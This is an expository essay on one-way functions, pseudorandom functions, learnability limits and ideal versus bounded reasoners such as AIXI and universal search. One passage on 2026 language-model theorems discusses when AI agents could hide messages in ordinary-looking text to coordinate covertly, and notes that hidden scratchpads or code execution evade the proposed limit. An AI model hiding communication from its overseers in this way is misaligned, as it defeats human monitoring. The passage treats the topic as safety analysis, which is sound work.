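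The proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal has a similar restriction: it assumes that the attacker can only submit guesses and learn whether each is right, as with the second of the two oracles above. Someone attacking a real cipher has its complete description and can look for patterns in how it works. For example, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key by trial division is far beyond the capacity of the observable universe, but the best published methods for ordinary computers exploit regularities in whole numbers and need roughly 2¹¹² operations. If each operation erased one bit at Landauer's minimum energy, the attack would use about four hours' output from a large power station. Shor's algorithm would need only billions of steps on a large enough quantum computer. Physics sets a minimum energy for each erasure and a maximum computing speed for each kilogram, but the number of steps depends on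 the algorithm, and no proof rules out a practical attack on any cipher whose key is much shorter than the messages it protects.

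## What one-way functions rule out, if they exist

If one-way functions exist, some short, fast programs behave in ways that no efficient learner can predict from examples. Theorists proved this during the 1980s and 1990s by turning a one-way function first into a bit that is hard to guess, then into a long string that looks random, and finally into a function that looks random.

### From a hard-to-guess bit to functions that look random

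A one-way function may reveal much of its input. If f is one-way, so is the function that takes a pair (x, y) of equal-length strings to (f(x), y), which reveals half its input. So no particular bit of the input has to be hard to guess. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that a random combination of the bits is always hard to guess. For a random string r as long as x, the combination b(x, r) is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, only the third position counts, so b is 1. Given f(x) and r, no efficient algorithm can guess b(x, r) with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss.

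The proof turns a good guesser into a method for inverting f. If the guesser were always right, an r with a single 1 in position i would reveal the ith bit of x. A guesser that is right for only 90% of strings r might fail on all n strings of that form. The inverter can instead choose r at random and run the guesser on both r and r with its ith bit flipped. If both guesses are right, they differ exactly when the ith bit of x is 1. Both are right for at least 80% of choices of r, so a majority vote over many choices gives the bit.

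With a guesser that is right only 51% of the time, at least one of the two guesses could be wrong in 98% of cases. Goldreich and Levin therefore designed the inverter to get only one of the two answers from the guesser and supply the other itself. The inverter picks a number of random strings proportional to log n and tries every combination of values that b could take on them. There are only polynomially many combinations, and one is right. Since the values of b on two strings determine its value on their bitwise sum, the right combination also gives correct answers for polynomially many other strings, which is enough for the majority vote. Applying f to each resulting candidate shows which one is a preimage.

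The second step is easiest when f is a permutation, meaning it maps the n-bit strings one to one onto themselves. A procedure that takes x and r and outputs f(x), r and b(x, r) then turns 2n random bits into 2n + 1 bits that no efficient test can tell from random. The first 2n bits are random, so any efficient test that could distinguish the whole string from random could be used to guess the last bit better than chance. Setting the last bit aside and running the procedure again on the other 2n bits yields another such bit. Repeating this gives a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string no efficient test can tell from random.

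For other one-way functions, f(x) may be far from uniform. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to build a generator from any one-way function. Liu and Pass describe the simpler case in which every output has about the same number of preimages. In that case, the generator hashes x and f(x) to strings slightly shorter than the randomness available in each, which makes the strings nearly uniform. It then appends a few hard-to-guess bits.

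A generator has to write out its whole output, which limits the length. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, avoided this limit with a tree. Let G be a generator that doubles the length of its seed, and let G₀(s) and G₁(s) be the left and right halves of its output. The secret key s sits at the root, and each input is a path down from it, with G₀ for every 0 and G₁ for every 1. For 3-bit inputs the tree looks like this:

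```
                          s
            ┌──────0──────┴──────1──────┐
            s0                          s1
     ┌──0───┴───1──┐             ┌──0───┴───1──┐
    s00           s01           s10           s11
  ┌0─┴─1─┐      ┌0─┴─1─┐      ┌0─┴─1─┐      ┌0─┴─1─┐
 s000   s001   s010   s011   s100   s101   s110   s111
```

The value for input 010 is s010, or G₀(G₁(G₀(s))). With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, too many for any computer to store, but someone with the key can compute any leaf by applying G 128 times.

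These are pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the key can compute such a function quickly, but no efficient test without the key can tell it from a completely random function, as Bogdanov and Rosen define the term in *Pseudorandom Functions*. The test may choose each input based on earlier outputs. The security proof replaces the tree's labels with truly random strings, one level at a time from the top. A test that detected the change at some level could also tell G's output from random. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε against G, then a test that makes q queries on k-bit inputs has an advantage of at most about k × q × ε. With 128-bit inputs, 2⁴⁰ queries and ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, this bound is 2⁻³³.

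Conversely, a pseudorandom function requires a one-way function, so one exists if and only if the other does. Bogdanov and Rosen find this remarkable because a one-way function only has to make its input hard to recover, while a pseudorandom function must show no detectable pattern.

### Functions that no efficient learner can learn

Bogdanov and Rosen begin with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. If one-way functions exist, there are programs whose replies to new inputs no efficient learner can predict from earlier replies.

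Leslie Valiant gave learning a formal definition in 1984. A learner sees inputs drawn from some distribution, together with an unknown function's answers, and must produce a predictor that is almost always right on new inputs from the same distribution. No efficient learner can do this for pseudorandom functions. If one could, a tester could train it on some of a function's answers and check its prediction for a new input. The prediction would usually be right for a pseudorandom function, but only half the time for a random function with one-bit answers. The tester could therefore efficiently distinguish the two, which the definition of pseudorandom functions rules out. The same argument applies to learners that do only noticeably better than chance, and to learners that choose their own examples.

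Finding the key takes too much computation, even when the learner has enough data to identify it. Suppose the key has 128 bits, each answer is one bit, and a wrong key gives the right answer on about half of all inputs. After 200 random examples, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is about 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁷², so the examples almost certainly identify the key.

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended the result to much simpler functions under a stronger assumption, such as the hardness of factoring products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Anyone with an efficient learner for logical formulas could use it to factor such numbers, even if it predicted only slightly better than chance. The same is true of efficient learners for finite automata (machines with a fixed set of states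 that read their input once) and for constant-depth threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks.

Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. With public-key encryption, anyone can produce as many examples of correct decryption as they like by encrypting their own messages. The decryption function is simple, since the owner of the private key can compute it quickly. If an eavesdropper could learn it from the examples, the encryption would be insecure.

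These results hold whatever form the learner's predictor takes, as long as it runs efficiently. Some earlier hardness results were weaker because they applied only when the learner had to express its answer in a particular form. For example, learning a certain type of two-part logical formula is NP-hard if the answer must be a formula of the same type, but takes polynomial time if the learner may use another form.

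*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* showed under similar assumptions that letting a learner choose its examples does not help it learn logical formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits. It does help with finite automata. Angluin had shown in 1987 that a learner can identify one efficiently if it may ask about inputs of its choice and get counterexamples to its guesses. So whether a function can be learned efficiently can depend on what the learner may observe.

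### If one-way functions do not exist

If there are no one-way functions, an efficient learner can succeed on average. Consider a process that draws a random key and random inputs, then outputs the inputs with their answers. The process is easy to compute, so without one-way functions an efficient algorithm can work backward from the data to a key that fits, and use it to predict new answers. (Strictly, the definition guarantees this only for infinitely many key lengths.)

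Impagliazzo and Levin proved a more general version in 1990, in which the algorithm is given the beginning of an output from any efficient random process and can draw a continuation with approximately the right probabilities. Liu and Pass call this universal extrapolation, and it is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo adds in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) that an inverter would allow nearly optimal compression of data from any known efficient process.

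Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if the length of a string's shortest fast program is hard to compute on average. To show that this hardness implies one-way functions, they defined a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. An algorithm that inverts this function can find the shortest program for a string z by looking for a preimage of (1, z), then of (2, z), and so on until it succeeds. So if the length is hard to compute on average, the function must be hard to invert at least some of the time, which is enough to construct a one-way function.

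The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have short programs, consisting of the generator and a seed, while random strings almost never do. An algorithm that always found the shortest length would therefore distinguish the two. But an algorithm that is only usually right might fail on exactly the generator's outputs, because they can be a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass solved this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a low enough error rate cannot fail on nearly all of them.

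The length is easy to approximate. For a random n-bit string, the guess n is within d log n of the true length with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵈ, for any constant d. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than always guessing n.

*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes Hirahara's 2023 theorem connecting one-way functions to NP-hardness. If NP problems are hard in the worst case, even for algorithms that make random choices, then one-way functions exist exactly when approximating a related measure of compressibility is NP-hard. Proving that this approximation is NP-hard would therefore show that the worst-case assumption, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, is enough for cryptography.

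### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper sorts the possible answers to these questions into five worlds.

| World | What is true there | What a reasoner could do | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Solve any problem whose solutions it can check quickly | Almost none |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Solve most problems that anyone can find | Almost none |
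| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Learn many processes from examples, while other problems remain too hard | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Set hard puzzles with known answers | Digital signatures, and encryption between people who already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on a secret with a stranger over a public channel | Nearly every known application |

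In Algorithmica a computer could find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down. It could also learn any task that a simple program can perform, by finding the simplest program that matches an expert's examples. It could use the same method to learn to imitate any person or machine, so nobody could prove their identity remotely by what they know.

Heuristica looks similar, but the time to solve a problem there may depend on how long it took to find. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as finding it, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to find, it takes two hours to solve, so the second takes three hours to reach and six to solve. Each problem takes three times as long to reach as the last, so reaching the eleventh takes 59,049 hours, or nearly seven years. A long chain of research could therefore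 become infeasible even though typical problems are easy.

Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of his five possible worlds. Hard problems are common there, but nobody can generate one along with its solution, so they are useless for cryptography. He expects progress there to be slow in most fields, as it is in reality, although a reasoner could use the Impagliazzo–Levin method to learn an unknown algorithm from its inputs and outputs.

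Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world because RSA appeared secure, but he called public-key cryptography "fragile at best". At the time, all the known secure systems relied on factoring, discrete logarithms or close relatives. Lattice problems have since provided an alternative. The boundary between Minicrypt and Cryptomania may be a matter of degree. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) cites work by Ball and colleagues in which a single interactive problem characterizes either one-way functions or secret agreement between strangers, depending on the size of one gap.

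Impagliazzo's classification assumes that if an efficient algorithm exists, people know it. But P could equal NP without anyone having found an efficient algorithm, and a more capable reasoner might be the first to find one. The classification also leaves out problems that are easy in practice but not easy on average in the formal sense. *rethinking hueristica* (2024), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that people now seem to live in Heuristica and Cryptomania at once, solving many real NP problems while their cryptography stays secure. Impagliazzo's definitions rule this out, because Heuristica requires NP problems to be easy on average for every distribution that an efficient program can sample, including those that generate cryptographic keys.

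### Two theorems from 2026 about language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. Impagliazzo and Levin's extrapolation result implies that if one-way functions did not exist, efficient language models could generate any text that an ordinary efficient program can. Arnon and colleagues studied what such models cannot do if one-way functions exist.

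A simple example is a text made up of f(x) followed by x, for a random x. An ordinary program chooses x first, computes f(x), and prints the two in reverse order. A model that writes from left to right has to produce f(x) without having chosen x, and then find a preimage. If it could do this reliably, an attacker could give it any value of f as the start of the text and read a preimage from its output. The theorem measures the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the divergence were at most log n, the attacker would succeed with probability at least 1/n. The limit disappears if the model may insert tokens anywhere, because it can write x first and then put f(x) in front.

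Private memory also helps, but only if there is enough of it. Arnon and colleagues proved that a model without it can imitate one with k bits of private memory by being about 2ᵏ times larger, so about log n bits make little difference. With that much memory or less, no efficient model that fills in its output in a fixed order can closely reproduce the outputs of a pseudorandom generator. Under the same limit, two models that share no secret in advance cannot use public-key methods to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Arnon and colleagues suggest this limit as a safeguard against covert coordination between AI agents.

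The theorem applies to models that keep nothing between steps except what the visible text determines. A model that works in a hidden scratchpad before it answers has a large private memory, and a model that runs code can call an ordinary generator, so the limit does not cover many of the AI agents in use in 2026.

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) examines learning instead of generation. Its model is a single artificial neuron that computes a weighted sum of the preceding tokens, using fixed weights, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The neuron appends each output to its input and repeats. The paper proves that such a neuron can simulate any circuit of s gates in about s² steps.

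The neuron reuses the same weights at every step, and each weight applies to the token a fixed distance back. The simulation therefore has to time the gates' outputs so that no two pairs of gates are the same number of steps apart. For example, four gates could produce their values at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, where the six pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps apart. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn all such neurons from inputs and final answers alone, because a neuron can simulate the circuit for a pseudorandom function.

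The problem becomes easy if the learner sees every intermediate token. Each token shows whether a weighted sum was at least zero, which gives one linear inequality for the unknown weights, and linear programming efficiently finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Intermediate steps can also reveal a lot in the tree for 3-bit inputs. The calculation for 010 passes through the label s0, and anyone who knows G and sees s0 can compute the values for all four inputs that begin with 0.

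Magen and colleagues also tested the positive result on images. They gave a single neuron, whose output could be any nonnegative number, another network's wiring but not its weights, and trained it on 4,000 records of that network's intermediate values. The original network classified 72.15% of test images correctly and the neuron 72.11%, and the two agreed on 99.5% of images. The experiment supports the claim that complete traces make learning easy, but it does not test the hardness result.

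### Learning outside cryptography

The theorems about learning prove that no efficient learner succeeds on every function with a small circuit. They don't show how often an unlearnable function would come up in practice. The functions in the proofs depend on a long random key that the learner never sees, and a learner might fail on all of them while succeeding on everything else it encounters. There is also no general method for proving that a natural problem is hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote in their survey that nobody had yet found the right techniques to apply the theory to natural problems and distributions.

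In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails to find a short, fast program for almost all sequences in some family, even though every sequence in the family has one. Silva also built a search engine for such programs and tested it on integer sequences from a public encyclopedia and on cellular automata, which are simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. A result counted only if the program was shorter than the observed data and correctly predicted terms the engine had not seen.

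The engine succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 candidates, or 61%. Many candidates were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences, or 29%. It found a 74.5-bit program for the center column of Rule 30, a cellular automaton whose output looks chaotic. An irregular appearance is therefore weak evidence that a sequence is hard to learn. But we can infer little from the test about how common unlearnable functions are in nature, because the automata all follow simple rules and people chose the integer sequences for their mathematical interest.

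Scientists can also often observe the steps between a process's input and its output. A meteorologist can measure the weather every hour between one day and the next, and a biologist can stop a chemical reaction partway through. Such measurements may make it possible to learn a process that would otherwise look random, just as intermediate steps make Magen and colleagues' neuron learnable. A cipher's designer, by contrast, takes care to keep the intermediate values secret.

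## Reasoners with unlimited computation and reasoners that must compute

A learner with unlimited time could learn a pseudorandom function from a few hundred examples by trying every key. Several formal theories of ideal reasoning describe a mind like this, which draws every conclusion its evidence supports, however much computation that takes. These theories define perfect prediction, action and belief exactly, but each must change a great deal when computation is limited.

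### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. It uses a computer that runs programs whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, and M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x. A given L-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−L), so shorter programs count more. To predict the bit after x, the method compares M(x0) with M(x1) and picks the bit with the higher probability.

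If some program of L bits prints the whole sequence, this method makes at most L wrong predictions, however long the sequence is. Each wrong prediction at least halves M, because the bit that came next had at most half of the remaining probability. M starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−L), because the L-bit program always fits the sequence. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the corresponding result for sequences with real randomness. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most a constant multiple of √E more errors.

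No program can match Solomonoff's method on every sequence. As with the halting problem, a short program can run any computable predictor and always print the opposite of its guess. The predictor is then wrong every time, while Solomonoff's method would make only finitely many errors on the same sequence. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding the weight of each one that prints x. But a program that hasn't printed x yet might still do so, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to tell whether it will.

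### AIXI and AIXItl

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) extended this method from prediction to action. At each step, an agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose optimally later.

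AIXI is further from being computable than Solomonoff's predictions. Leike and Hutter call a function limit computable if some program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. They argue that an ideal must meet this standard to be useful in practical research. Solomonoff's predictions meet it, but AIXI as originally defined, with an unlimited future, does not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and such ties are hard to detect. Leike and Hutter showed that a version of AIXI is limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and uses a modified definition of expected reward.

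Another problem is that AIXI's hypotheses cover only worlds whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, and AIXI itself is not computable even in this weak sense. A world that contains a second AIXI may therefore fall outside its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) widens the range of possible worlds for this reason.

Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, limits each candidate program to l bits and t steps per decision. Before it starts, it goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proved never to overestimate their expected reward. For each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It takes about t × 2^l operations per decision.

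Setting l = 400 allows programs of only 50 bytes, and 2^l alone is then more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers how AIXI and AIXItl would deal with RSA. The rule "factor the public key and use the factors to decrypt" is short, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. AIXItl would have to find the factors, and Hutter concludes that no practical amount of preparation would be enough. AIXI is ideal in how much it learns from each observation, but its definition ignores how long that learning takes.

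### Levin's universal search

A theorem Levin published in 1973 describes a different kind of ideal. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added polynomial. Search problems here are those whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as factoring or inverting a one-way function.

The algorithm is simple enough that *Universal Search* (2003), a blog post, explains it in a paragraph. It lists all programs and spends half its time running the first, a quarter running the second, an eighth running the third, and so on. Whenever a program prints a possible answer, the algorithm checks it and stops if it is right. If the fastest program for factoring is number i on the list, the algorithm takes at most about 2^i times as long as that program, whatever the size of the number being factored.

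So for these problems, we already have an algorithm, universal search, whose running time is within a constant factor of the least possible. If P = NP, universal search already finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. The definition of a one-way function refers to every efficient algorithm, but it would be enough to test universal search, because if any efficient program can invert a function f on a fair share of inputs, universal search can too.

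The constant makes universal search useless. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version in which a program of L bits gets a share 2^(−L) of the time. If the best factoring program is 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) long, universal search may take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as long as that program. It would be certain to beat trial division only on numbers longer than about 16,000 bits, for which both methods would need at least 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it beats older ones only on inputs too large ever to occur.

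Hutter reduced the factor to 5 for any well-defined problem by also searching for proofs. One process writes out all possible proofs and looks for one showing that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit. A second computes these limits for the given input, and a third runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. Most of the remaining overhead is a fixed delay of more than 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits.

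Hutter's example was matrix multiplication. Since 2002, Hutter's program has in principle been able to multiply large enough matrices about as fast as OpenAI's method of October 2026. But if a formal proof of the method's speed is a million bits long, the program needs more than 2^1,000,000 steps to reach that proof, because it tries all the shorter ones first. OpenAI's system found the method without that search.

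The example suggests that a large part of intelligence is the ability to avoid search. Silva illustrates this with a family of programs that have k unknown binary digits and score zero for every wrong combination. A search that uses only the scores needs about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, or 6 × 10²⁹ for k = 100. Someone who instead works backward from the program's first output can calculate each of the 100 digits with a few arithmetic operations. Silva also proved that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into a score-based search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try.

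In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constant in universal search has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove hard theorems, so Levin infers that brains must contain an efficient, general method of guessing. Each wasted bit in a program's description doubles the search time, so a language in which useful ideas are short would make the search much faster. Levin calls this "just a feeling", and asks whether some algorithm for a problem like coloring maps is so good that no other can beat it tenfold, even on an infinite selection of cases, but nobody knows the answer.

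Levin's argument is plausible for mathematics, where people reuse ideas that have worked before. It gives less reason to expect a shortcut to finding a random key. No language can describe most 128-bit keys in much less than 128 bits, so a guesser has to use the public key or the encrypted text to narrow the search, which a one-way function prevents.

### Logical omniscience

Ideal theories of belief also leave out computation less obviously. In standard probability theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly rational agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

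An agent with perfectly consistent probabilities would be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Public-key cryptography would not be secure against such an agent, because the factors of a public key follow from the rules of arithmetic and the agent would know them as soon as it saw the key. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to avoid the problem. One is to list the sentences the agent knows, and another is to count as knowledge only what the agent's own algorithm can work out.

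Aaronson argues for something close to the second in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by computing 40² − 3². Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although both answers express the same fact. He argues that knowing the answer to a question usually means having a fast method for a whole family of similar questions. People know a fast method for multiplication but not for factoring.

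Mathematicians already use the word "known" this way. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, but nobody would say that this number is known. We have a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^43,112,609 − 1, but nobody has a fast method that provably produces the next prime.

A theory of knowledge usually assumes that agents know whatever follows from what they know, which makes them omniscient. Aaronson points out that the same rule does not lead to omniscience when it is applied to knowing how to do things. In 1965 Alan Cobham started from a few easy functions, including addition and multiplication, and allowed a few ways of combining them, such as feeding the output of one into another. This produces exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent could know how to compute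 all of them and still be unable to factor large numbers, if factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Aaronson raises three objections to this account. First, an agent that already knows every polynomial-time function would seem to have no algorithms left to learn. Aaronson replies that the agent may have the ability without knowing which algorithm to use, but accepts that this requires a further theory. Second, it is unclear which family a question belongs to. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite looks hard if the family is large numbers, but easy if it is numbers ending in 0. Third, perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, so strictly speaking the account implies that anyone who knows the rules can play perfectly.

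Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem. But on this account, people may be unable to name a number's factors because no fast method exists, not just because they haven't found one.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the requirement of perfect consistency with a weaker one. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. The agent's beliefs are acceptable if no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

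Suppose the agent prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of the digits are 7, so a trader who sells one share on each digit makes an average of 5 cents a share, and the profits grow without limit. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents. If no efficient trader can predict the digits any better, the price for each digit stays near 10 cents until someone calculates that digit. For each bit of a pseudorandom generator's output, the corresponding probability is 50%.

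Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this standard. It learns many patterns in mathematics long before it could prove the individual cases, and in the limit its beliefs become fully consistent. But it runs more and more of all the possible traders, which makes it extremely slow, and the bounds on how soon its guarantees apply are poor. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm shows that an agent can be reasonable without being omniscient, but it gives little help in designing one that thinks quickly.

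### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

The amount of information in data also depends on how much the observer can compute. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 256-bit seed to a million bits, and an observer knows the generator but not the seed. Only 2²⁵⁶ of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings can occur. With unlimited time, the observer can read the first 300 bits and try every seed. Almost certainly only the true seed fits, and the observer can then predict the other 999,700 bits. For this observer the string contains 256 bits of information, which is also its Shannon entropy.

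If the generator is secure, a bounded observer cannot predict the next bit from the earlier ones and can do no better than record all million bits.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what such an observer can learn. They consider all programs that can, within T steps, both generate strings and calculate the probability of any given string. For random data X, they choose the program P that minimizes

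|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, P*, they define

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the amount of structure the observer can find
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks random.

A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity, since a short program predicts it completely. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

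Finzi and colleagues proved that if no efficient test can tell a generator's n-bit output from random bits with advantage above ε, the output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε and its epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a small constant. The theorem is asymptotic, but if ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ in the example, it gives an entropy of at least about 999,998 bits and an epiplexity of at most about c. An unbounded observer's best program would include the generator's code, but a bounded observer would do best to treat the string as coin tosses.

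Since program space is too large to search, the experiments use neural networks. The simpler method takes the network's prediction error on each piece of training data when it first saw it, subtracts its error on the same piece at the end of training, and adds up the differences. Random data give a total near zero because the network never improves, and simple data give a small total because it improves right away. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a low-compute signal for training a network directly.

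In one experiment, language models were trained on 100 million tokens to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. For Rule 15, which behaves periodically, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so both measures were low. For Rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the models kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high. For Rule 30, the models made no progress.

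Predicting the Rule 30 data by direct simulation takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, although Finzi and colleagues describe the data as intractable to predict with limited computation. Their result therefore shows what these networks failed to learn, not how much computation the task requires.

In another experiment, the models saw all but h cells of a 32-cell row and had to predict the row four steps later under Rule 30. They eventually predicted as well as an observer with unlimited computation could, but the computation needed to train them grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were testing all 2^h ways to fill the hidden cells.

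The team also compared text, chess games and small images, using up to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and more than 99% of the information in the images looked random. This fits the observation that training on text improves a model's performance on many other tasks.

The order of the data mattered in chess. Models that were given the final position first and then had to predict the moves had a harder prediction task but learned more structure. They were later clearly better at judging which side was ahead, though only about equally good at chess puzzles. This supports the idea that epiplexity measures something reusable, but chess is a single case, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

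### Would enough hardware approach the ideal?

One objection is that these differences between ideal and bounded reasoners are temporary, because a mind with enough hardware would come arbitrarily close to the ideal. Some of the theory supports this. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave increasingly like AIXI as its limits on time, program length and proof length increase, and the limit-computable version of AIXI eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best action.

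Sometimes extra computation does make a problem simpler. Finzi and colleagues also trained models that could write out the intermediate steps of Rule 54. With little computation, these models did worse than models that predicted the final state directly and had to learn how the moving patterns behave. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and their epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The researchers consider this case unusual. They suggest that simulating basic physics might likewise give a much simpler model of natural data, but would take more computation than any physical observer could perform.

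The trouble with the objection is that faster hardware helps very slowly when the only method is search. Each doubling of speed lets AIXItl consider programs one bit longer, so a computer a billion times faster can consider programs only about 30 bits longer. With the 256-bit seed, predictions hardly improve as the search proceeds. After 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, the chance of having found the seed is 2⁻¹⁵⁶, and without the seed the rest of the string looks as random as before. If the seed were 64 bits long, a machine that tries 10¹⁸ seeds a second would get through all of them in about 18 seconds and could then predict the entire string.

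For ordinary data, the amount of data can limit what a network learns before the hardware does. Finzi and colleagues estimate from published trends in model performance that, with unlimited computation, the structure a network extracts from a data set of D tokens grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where β describes how fast the network's errors fall as it gets more data. If β were 1/3, eight times as much data would yield four times as much structure. At that limit, more hardware would add nothing without more data. The estimate applies to networks trained in the usual way, and a different kind of learner might extract more.

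Better algorithms can speed up a computation far more than better hardware can. For factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key, switching from trial division to the best methods mathematicians have published helps as much as making the computer 2⁹⁰⁰ times faster. A superintelligence might find another improvement of this kind, if one exists.

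## Hard problems in practice: solvers and trained networks

Better algorithms have also made many NP-hard problems manageable in practice, although nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Engineers check chip designs and software by turning them into logical formulas, some with millions of variables, and running a satisfiability solver. Trying every setting of a million variables would take 2^1,000,000 steps, yet solvers often finish within minutes. This is consistent with the theory, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst inputs.

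### Satisfiability solvers

Most solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning, a method from the 1990s. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not a, or b", "not b, or c" and "not b, or not c". If the solver guesses that a is true, the first clause makes b true. The second clause then requires c to be true, and the third requires it to be false. The solver traces the contradiction back to b and adds the clause "not b" to the formula, so it never tries b = true again. A single learned clause can rule out an enormous number of settings.

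Industrial formulas suit this method because people design circuits and programs in parts that interact in limited ways. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described a planning problem with nearly 7,000 variables that becomes easy once 12 particular variables are assigned values. Those 12 have only 4,096 possible settings, though a solver still has to discover which 12 they are.

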